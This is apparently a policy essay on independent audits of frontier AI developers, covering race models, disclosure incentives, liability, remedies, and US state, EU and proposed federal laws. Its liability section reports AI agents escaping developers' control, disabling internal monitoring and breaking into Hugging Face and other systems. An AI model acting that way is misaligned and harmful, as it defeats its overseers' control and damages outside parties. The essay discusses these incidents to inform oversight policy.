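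Adding auditors won't by itself improve audits. In Gujarat, more audit firms wanted to join the experiment than it could use, and under the old system firms competed by selling cheap reports. A larger supply gives a company more chances to find a lenient auditor, unless someone else chooses the auditor or rechecks the work.

Lawmakers could first require audits that the present workforce can manage, and require deeper ones later. Brundage and colleagues think existing organisations could probably provide AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits widely if they drew on outside talent. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI instead requires outside evaluations, at least where a company can find qualified evaluators. This avoids forcing companies to buy bad audits, but a company that would rather not be audited has little reason to search hard for evaluators.

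## What a developer gives away by being audited first

A developer can have good reasons not to search hard for an auditor. The auditor will see trade secrets, a published report may show rivals how far ahead or behind the company is, and lawyers may quote the report's criticisms in court. If the other companies refuse audits, the first to accept one bears these disadvantages alone.

### Secrets

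Countries that try to limit their weapons have a similar problem with inspectors, which *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but they may also notice weaknesses that would help their own country attack or arm more effectively. When one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, both go on arming even though a deal would leave both better off. In the paper's model, if inspections could reveal only cheating, the two countries could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

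Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which inspectors would have had to visit.

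How bad the trade-off is depends on which secrets auditors would learn while getting the evidence they need. To check a limit on computing power, they need chip counts and logs of training runs, which reveal something about a company's costs but little about how it trains its models. A limit on progress is harder to check without exposing secrets, because an auditor who wants to know where the progress came from has to study the training methods that the company keeps secret.

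Model weights need a different kind of protection from training methods. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, but an auditor can test the model on the company's own machines without holding a copy. A training method is worth less than a finished model, but anyone who understands it can remember it and use it elsewhere.

The trade-off should be milder between companies than between enemy states. Coe and Vaynman assume that the inspecting country can use whatever it learns, whereas an evaluator such as METR doesn't build frontier models. A method could still reach a rival if an individual evaluator worked for both companies or later took a job at the rival. But researchers who change jobs already carry know-how between developers, probably more of it than a handful of evaluators could.

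Some facts are sensitive mainly because of their timing. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) reviews what a company could disclose before a large training run. A rival that knew when the run would end might bring forward its own release. The planned computing power would hint at the new model's cost and ability. A description of the training data might give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Belfield would weigh the sensitivity of each item against the public benefit of disclosing it, and give the most sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. For example, a company could say publicly that its security was adequate and tell officials privately which of five standard security levels it had reached.

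Such figures are much less useful to rivals once the model is old. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have suffered from the training data they released in their December argument about speed limits. An auditor could therefore publish the conclusions of a baseline audit immediately and hold back the numbers for a year.

### Knowing where rivals stand

A baseline audit may also change how rivals behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a precaution level s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures hostility. When e = 1, a team considers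 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing, e is 1, and both know that the leader is 0.4 ahead. If the leader chose precautions of 0.7, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it would rather take that gamble than lose. The leader therefore cuts its precautions to 0.4. Now the follower could draw level only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it gives up. The leader wins with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If it had been ahead by 1 or more, it could have taken full precautions.

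The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| Hostility (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Frontier developers test their own models, so the last two columns are closer to the choice they face. Publishing everyone's capability raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more relative to skill.

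Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) instead vary how much a small lead improves a country's chance of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes how racers who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut corners on safety to win if they are close.

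Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are close together, so publishing their exact positions could well have the second effect. A ranking might also provoke the company at the bottom, as falling behind seemed to provoke players in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. But companies can already test each other's released models, so they would learn something new from a baseline audit mainly about unreleased ones.

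Both race models leave out the main reason for an audit, which is to let developers agree to slow down, check whether a rival has done so, and respond. The racers in these models learn about each other's capability but can't do any of this. In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can watch each other and stop, Fudenberg and Koh find that slower news about a rival makes both firms push the technology further into danger. Even with instant news, the firms go some way before stopping. The result also requires each firm to trust that the other is rational.

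Auditors should therefore publish evidence of restraint before evidence of capability. In the earlier example of a company that may raise its research computing by 20 per cent over its January level, rivals need to know whether it has stayed within that limit, but only the auditor needs to know whether the January level was 100 units or 150. This won't work for every pledge. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead depends on how close its competitors are, and an auditor's report that they are very close might make a race worse.

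### Blame

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. There is no sign that an audit prompted the suit, but the case shows how a prosecutor can use a company's knowledge of its own risks against it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

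Much of California's evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring, and a paper in which its researchers found that more capable models are harder to supervise. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

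Such records could help with both of the state's legal claims, which International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. The unfair competition claim is that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and a private warning that contradicts a public assurance is useful evidence. The public nuisance claim is that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the social value, which is easier to argue if the company knew of the harm and went ahead. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

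When Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleged that the company had disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside it. An auditor's report could serve as evidence of such a warning. Keeping the report confidential offers limited protection because a state can subpoena records, as California did (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A company could commission the audit through its lawyers and claim privilege, but it would usually lose that privilege by showing the report to outsiders, and rivals won't be persuaded to slow down by an audit they can't read.

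A company that avoids looking for problems can also be sued for not looking. California accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and of learning about the attack days later from the victim. It also complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company's monitor misses 50 of 200 staged break-ins. If the company fixes the monitor by April, the report becomes evidence of care. If the company does nothing and an agent escapes through the same gap in June, the report may be the strongest evidence against it. An unaudited rival with the same gap could also end up in court, but its accusers would have to prove that it should have known about it, which is harder. Staying unaudited is therefore an advantage, mostly for companies that would have ignored the findings.

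The fines alone would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 violations would cost the two named defendants $400,000 in total. A court might count the violations quite differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models or to give up profits could cost far more.

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, and California's suit names neither. But unaudited companies may be sued too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by advocacy groups, names five developers as defendants, although the incidents listed at the start involve only OpenAI and Anthropic.

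One company's findings can also create problems for its rivals. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls. After that public warning, Google or Meta would struggle to call a similar escape unforeseeable.

### When silence counts as bad news

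Refusing an audit also hurts a developer if customers and investors assume the worst about companies that say nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the logic in 1981. Suppose five developers would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 in a safety audit. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which, so while every developer is silent, customers treat each one as if it would score 50.

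1. The company with 90 publishes its score, because it gains 40 points of reputation.
2. Customers now expect an average of 40 from the rest, so the company with 70 publishes too.
3. The average falls to 30, and the company with 50 publishes.
4. The average falls to 20, and the company with 30 publishes. Everyone can now work out that the last company has 10.

This argument implies that a good company should welcome being first and that its rivals should soon have to follow, but it assumes that publishing does a company no harm. If the combined harm from lost secrets, lost position and blame equals 15 points, the company with 30 points would gain only 10 by publishing, so it stays silent. If the harm equals 25 points, the company with 50 also stays silent, and customers can't distinguish it from the two worst.

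Disclosure can also stall because qualified auditors are so scarce that a company without an audit can plausibly say it couldn't find one. A company can also publish a narrow, flattering test and let customers mistake it for a full audit. And if customers don't care about the results, disclosure never starts.

The voluntary pledges of 2023 are a discouraging precedent, because market pressure evidently didn't make most of the companies disclose how they protected their model weights. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators within a day is more encouraging, but he was matching an offer of access, and neither company had a result to publish. Pressure probably works better on access, because anyone can see whether a company has admitted auditors, but few people can compare two audit reports.

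### Making it cheaper to go first

Several remedies would lower the cost of being audited first, and some need no new technology or law.

| Remedy | What it protects | Main weakness | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site reading room | Weights and documents | Readers remember methods | Yes |
| Split audit team | Methods | Most of the team must trust the few who saw the evidence | Yes |
| Redaction rules fixed in advance | Secrets and exact position | The company may remove evidence that readers need | Yes |
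| Sealed figures | Exact position | The figures may have been false from the start | Yes |
| Cryptographic proof of compliance | Almost all secrets | It needs new hardware and trusted facilities | No |
| Safe harbour for auditors | Auditors who criticise a client | It doesn't protect the developer | Partly, by contract |
| Safe harbour for developers | Companies that repair what auditors find | It could excuse known dangers | No, it needs legislation |
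| Release of all results on one date | The first mover's reputation | Some companies may refuse | Yes, if they share an auditor or agree on a date |

Brundage and colleagues would combine the first two. A few auditors would read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and the rest would work from their conclusions. Cooling-off periods before auditors could join a developer would reduce the risk that they take the methods they read about with them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarize material too sensitive for any outsider to read. The errors that AI readers made in the Hugging Face inquiry are a reason to use such summaries cautiously.

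Brundage and colleagues want directors and executives to get the full audit report and the public to get a summary or redacted version. This protects secrets, but it also affects liability, because it creates a record that the people in charge knew about every problem in the report.

Sealing relies on a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a detailed file from the fingerprint. A company could publish the fingerprint of its January records and keep the records private. If a limit in June depended on the January level, an auditor could check that the records still matched the fingerprint. The company couldn't raise its January figure from 100 to 150 after learning the rule. But it could have written 150 in the first place, so an auditor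 still needs to examine the records in January.

More ambitious methods would let a company prove that it had obeyed a rule without showing anyone its work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a scheme that combines special verification hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where software can analyse confidential information without revealing it. They think states can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after a few years of serious work. Companies that trust a common auditor could probably use a simpler scheme.

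A safe harbour is a legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want one for auditors that would cover only those who follow established practice and would still let victims claim compensation. Developers could offer part of this today by promising in the audit contract not to sue over an unflattering report, though the promise would bind only the company that made it.

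Legislators would have to go further to reduce a developer's own fear of blame. They could, for instance, stop plaintiffs from using an audit finding to prove that a company knew about a fault, if the company had repaired it by a fixed deadline. A company that ignored the finding would lose this protection, and anyone harmed could still sue using other evidence. Without the deadline, the law would protect companies that documented dangers and left them in place.

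Publishing every company's results on the same date could immediately help the company that is audited first. METR's exercise in February and March already examined four rivals over the same period. A company could accept an audit in January and have the report held until its competitors' reports were ready in June, so that its faults weren't the only ones in the news. The reports should cover safeguards and leave out exact capabilities, because a joint release would otherwise show all the companies how close they were to one another. Belfield notes that, under competition law, sharing sensitive information with everyone or with a government raises fewer concerns than passing it privately among selected competitors.

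A company that dislikes its audit result might try to delay publication. The auditors could prevent this by setting the publication date at the start and keeping to it. With the results, they could list the developers they had offered to audit and how each one answered, so that no company on the list could claim it had failed to find an auditor.

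## The order that laws have adopted

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so none of them will have to volunteer first. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. The House voted for it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

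California and New York mainly require disclosure, while the European Union combines disclosure to its regulator with outside tests. The table gives the date each duty or power begins. Its last row shows the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that is not yet law.

| Law | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside evaluation | Independent audit | Power to block a model on safety grounds |
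|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published from 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2026, within 15 days | Developers only disclose how far they used it | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Published from 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, within 72 hours | Developers only disclose how far they used it | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published from 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, within 72 hours | Developers only disclose how far they used it | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | None |
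| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Given to the regulator, under duties that began on 2 August 2025 | From 2 August 2025, within 2 to 15 days under the code | The code requires it, with two exceptions | None | From 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Published one year after enactment | Within 72 hours, once a reporting channel opens | Up to a year after the first licensed verifier is available | Yearly, starting one year after enactment | On enactment, for emergencies |

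Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three states use the same core template. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it looks for and responds to catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) therefore finds nothing in California or New York law comparable to the Illinois audit.

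Under California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. July's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if a model above the law's computing threshold had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* highlights.

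### What Illinois auditors will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's safety rules, including the requirement to follow the developer's own framework. Auditors must also explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must show them unredacted documents, but it may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

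The audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework. If a company promises to test once a year whether its models can help with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that it ran the test, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether one test a year is enough. A company with modest promises could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious promises.

The law bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and an auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year. The law doesn't require developers to rotate auditors or have a second team recheck the work, so it leaves in place most of the pressure that the Gujarat experiment removed.

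A developer that skips the audit could be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the first fine might be no higher than the cost of the audit. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would be a much stronger deterrent, because a company that went a month without an auditor could owe $30 million.

### How disclosure came first

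Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from transparency to verification. Across the states, laws have followed that order. California began with publication, Illinois will add audits two years later, and no state has yet given officials the power to block a dangerous model. Within Illinois, however, the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day. The first auditors should still have frameworks to check, because California's law already requires the same companies to publish them.

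Legislators did not plan this sequence from the start. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill, would have required annual outside audits from 1 January 2026, according to LegiPlex. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later, and it took effect on the day those audits would have begun, according to the dates in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it relies on transparency.

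New York also dropped a limit from its bill. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A text on the New York State Senate website also requires developers to adopt a written safety protocol before deployment. After months of negotiation, the state replaced that version with one close to California's, and the governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither the ban nor an audit requirement. In both states, limits came last partly because politicians removed them from earlier bills.

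There is still a good case for the order. A law that makes companies publish and follow their frameworks gives auditors written claims to check. Once several companies have published, auditors and officials can compare the frameworks and work out what a common standard should contain. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The wait until 2028 gives auditors time to write them and train people. Limits need even more preparation, because a mistaken order to withdraw a model could cost a company far more than a mistaken audit.

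The case is weaker for the audits that Illinois requires. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so auditors had claims to check before any law passed. METR had begun reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. A modest compliance audit could probably have started in 2026, while officials worked on the harder question of whether the frameworks were adequate.

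The audit duty in SB 315 begins almost 18 months after the law was signed, which is a long delay by the standards of AI. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured in November, it would grow about 32-fold in that time. Auditors who arrive in 2028 could find a framework written for much weaker models. The public may wait longer for results, since the law requires developers to retain an auditor each year but sets no deadline for the auditor's report.

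### Europe's different order

The EU gave its regulator the power to restrict models without first requiring annual audits. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

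These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92), and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). A developer that refuses risks a fine. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

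The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter must test their models internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. A company may skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after leaving a public call open for 20 business days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties, but they can propose another way of doing so.

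The European Commission can therefore investigate a particular model and act on the result without waiting for a yearly audit. But it first has to notice a reason to investigate. A routine audit could reveal a problem that the developer had missed or kept to itself, whereas a regulator that relies on the developer's own documents may never learn that it should investigate.

### A withdrawal without an agreed test

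The United States tried limits before audits in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June to 1 July. The president's executive order on early government access to models, signed earlier that month, had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in practice. The testing framework the order called for was still undeveloped when the models were withdrawn. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it.

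Without an agreed test, outsiders couldn't tell what would restore access to the models or whether the 19 days had made them safer. Officials held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, and the company couldn't have checked in advance whether the model would cause concern. A company in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, because this may speed up its release more than better safeguards would.

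Despite this episode, governments should sometimes act before auditors do. If a model is helping someone build a weapon, it is better to issue a crude order immediately than to wait a year for a careful one. But an emergency order should specify the danger it addresses and the conditions for lifting it, so that an auditor can later check whether the company has met them.

The FRONTIER Act would require both. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk:

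1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and gives the company a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. It must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.
3. The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Renewing it takes a new finding.

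Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one followed, so a withdrawal as short as the one in June could begin and end without a judge examining it. The bill would also let officials act before anyone had agreed on a test, because it would require a technical assessment only for a final order, and only if the secretary had already published suitable methods.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to be a response to what happened in June, but an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls.

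### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in late July. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its main advance over Illinois is that it separates two questions which the state law runs together or leaves out:

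- A yearly compliance audit would ask whether a large developer follows its framework.
- A continuing assessment would ask whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The government would license the organisations that carry out the second kind of check. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so a company couldn't hide a bad result. They would also have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. In return, they would be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deliberate misconduct that led to death or serious injury. The immunity would remove one of the fears that keep auditors away from the riskiest systems, but it would leave victims with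 less recourse against a careless verifier.

On 29 September, the day companies signed the White House accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory review of AI models. OpenAI's June blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release, but the centre couldn't block them. If it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, so a shortage of government testers would speed up releases.

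Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, audits could start sooner, but a company could more easily pick a weak evaluator. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The principles Amodei published in November would give the government much broader powers.

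### When federal law replaces state law

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers like it because one national rule is simpler to follow than fifty state rules. The Anthropic draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded the wording was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, and its sponsors intend it to target the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

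In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that OpenAI's blueprint could end state rules before their replacement works. Congress can cancel state laws at once, she argues, but evaluation methods and qualified assessors will take years to build. She adds that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

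The FRONTIER Act came out a month after her analysis, and its deadlines fit the warning. It contains no delay for pre-emption. Suppose the president signed it on 1 March 2027:

1. On 1 March 2027, the states could no longer enforce their rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports. The commerce secretary could already issue emergency orders.
2. By 28 August 2027, federal officials would have to write minimum requirements for frameworks, write licensing rules for verifiers and open a channel for incident reports.
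3. By 1 March 2028, large developers would have to publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors.
4. If the first verifier with room for a client got its licence on 1 December 2027, the very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one.

For up to six months, developers might have no general duty to report incidents to any government, and for a year they would have no duty to publish a framework. The first mandatory audits would come two months later than under Illinois law. The assessments of adequacy have no fixed date, because the time limit for them starts only when a licensed verifier has capacity. Some federal duties would apply immediately, however, including a public report on each newly released frontier model, and companies could voluntarily keep their existing frameworks online.

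The clause could also be clearer. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court might have to decide whether duties that California imposed in 2026 count as new. The sponsors' summary suggests that the clause is meant to block those duties.

Congress could avoid most of the gap by ending each state duty only when its federal equivalent is in operation. Illinois's law offers a model, since it lets a developer follow federal rules instead once the state finds them substantially equivalent, and those rules must include independent audits. California's version of this clause doesn't mention audits. Under this approach, developers would face overlapping rules for a year or two, but the three state laws are so similar that the extra work should be modest.

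Khan also questions whether the country needs a new profession of private assessors for about five frontier laboratories. Government employees could assess them instead, which might be quicker to arrange and would keep the companies from paying their own examiners. But the government would still have to recruit from the same small pool of experts while offering public salaries. The Obernolte and Trahan draft implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, which Khan thinks could be tight once the centre has to compete with industry pay and build classified computing facilities.

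### Models below the threshold

All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definitions don't mention the computing power used to train another model whose outputs are used as training data, so a developer could use a very large model to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

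The threshold misses some leading models. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less training compute than the threshold, as Kaplan disclosed, and some of them advanced the frontier. If Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold, it counts as a frontier developer, but it has to publish risk assessments and report incidents only for models above the threshold. Its most capable model could therefore be exempt while an older, weaker one is covered. An Illinois auditor who found a serious problem with the exempt model might have no legal reason to include it in the report.

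The problem will probably grow as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a given level of ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. Next year, a model with that ability would need only about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the law would not cover it, although it would be just as dangerous.

California has a partial remedy. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, which they often can't do now. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim had to use estimates from Epoch AI to compare models with California's threshold. The FRONTIER Act goes in the wrong direction by allowing officials only to raise thresholds, even though it also tells them to set thresholds that capture the dangerous models and to account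 for gains in efficiency.

A lower compute threshold would help for a while. The EU and Anthropic's June framework both use 10^25 operations, which would cover a model trained with 7 × 10^25. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would also cover any model whose computing cost exceeded $100 million, but that would miss a capable model that cost less. It would be more reliable to cover every advanced model made by a company that spends, say, $1 billion on AI development. Officials could check spending against financial accounts, and the company couldn't avoid coverage by training more efficiently.

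### Do audits protect the biggest companies?

Large companies can sometimes use regulation to keep out competitors, because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a startup can't. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Khan compares audits and tests before release to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. She says the effect depends on where the law sets its threshold and on who pays.

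The usual reply is that the thresholds exempt small firms. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of companies that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Its assessments of adequacy would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A committee amendment to an earlier draft of California's bill added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law set the threshold at $500 million.

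A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million. That is unlikely to keep anyone out of a business in which training and chips cost billions. Finding an auditor could be harder than paying for one. A newly covered company in Illinois has 90 days to hire an auditor, and if its larger rivals have already booked the few qualified teams, it may have to accept a poor audit or break the law. Regulators could prevent this by letting new entrants wait if no competent auditor is available and they can prove they searched.

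Because the exemptions depend on revenue, a startup with $5 billion from investors and no product could train a model well above 10^26 operations and owe no audit under any of these American texts. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. A threshold based on spending, with no revenue test, would close this gap and still exempt ordinary startups.

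Capture is a more serious danger in the standards than in the thresholds. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal testing centre develop its methods with the companies, using measurements they supply. If the companies helped decide how to measure dangerous progress, they could favour tests their own models pass, and a startup would have to meet a standard written around its competitors' products. Officials need the companies' expertise, so excluding the companies would probably make the tests worse. Khan would instead have the public body publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final say over them.

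## The same dispute between states

A national law can make every developer it covers hire an auditor by the same date. Nobody can impose such a law on two rival powers, so each has to consent, and each would like the other to give something up first. The United States and the Soviet Union had this argument over the atomic bomb in 1946.

### Inspectors first or a ban first

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. According to his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when this system was working and penalties for violators were in place. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

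Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded five days later by proposing the reverse order in a text that the UN catalogues as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Every signatory would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, and would destroy any stocks within three months of ratification. A system of control could come later, and the veto would stay.

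Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the United States' wartime research, warned in September 1944 that the American lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development. After that, they thought, security would depend on an international agreement that prevented secret research and surprise attacks. If the United States destroyed its bombs under a ban that nobody checked, a country that built some in secret could end up with the only ones in the world. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, cited a precedent, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a New Zealand newspaper article. Thirty countries had signed a protocol in 1925 against using gas or bacteria in war, yet all the major states had kept researching these weapons and held large stocks of them.

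Moscow also had good reasons to refuse. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would enter Soviet mines and factories early on, in return for an American promise to disarm at some later stage. In the meantime the United States would keep its bombs, and it exploded two of them in tests at Bikini that July. Inspectors' reports could have helped American planners choose targets. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union would probably lose any argument about whether it was time to disarm.

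Neither government could try the other's order and back out if it went badly. The Soviet Union could never take back a map of its industry once American planners had seen it. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs with the scientists and factories it still had, but perhaps not before a country that cheated had used its advantage.

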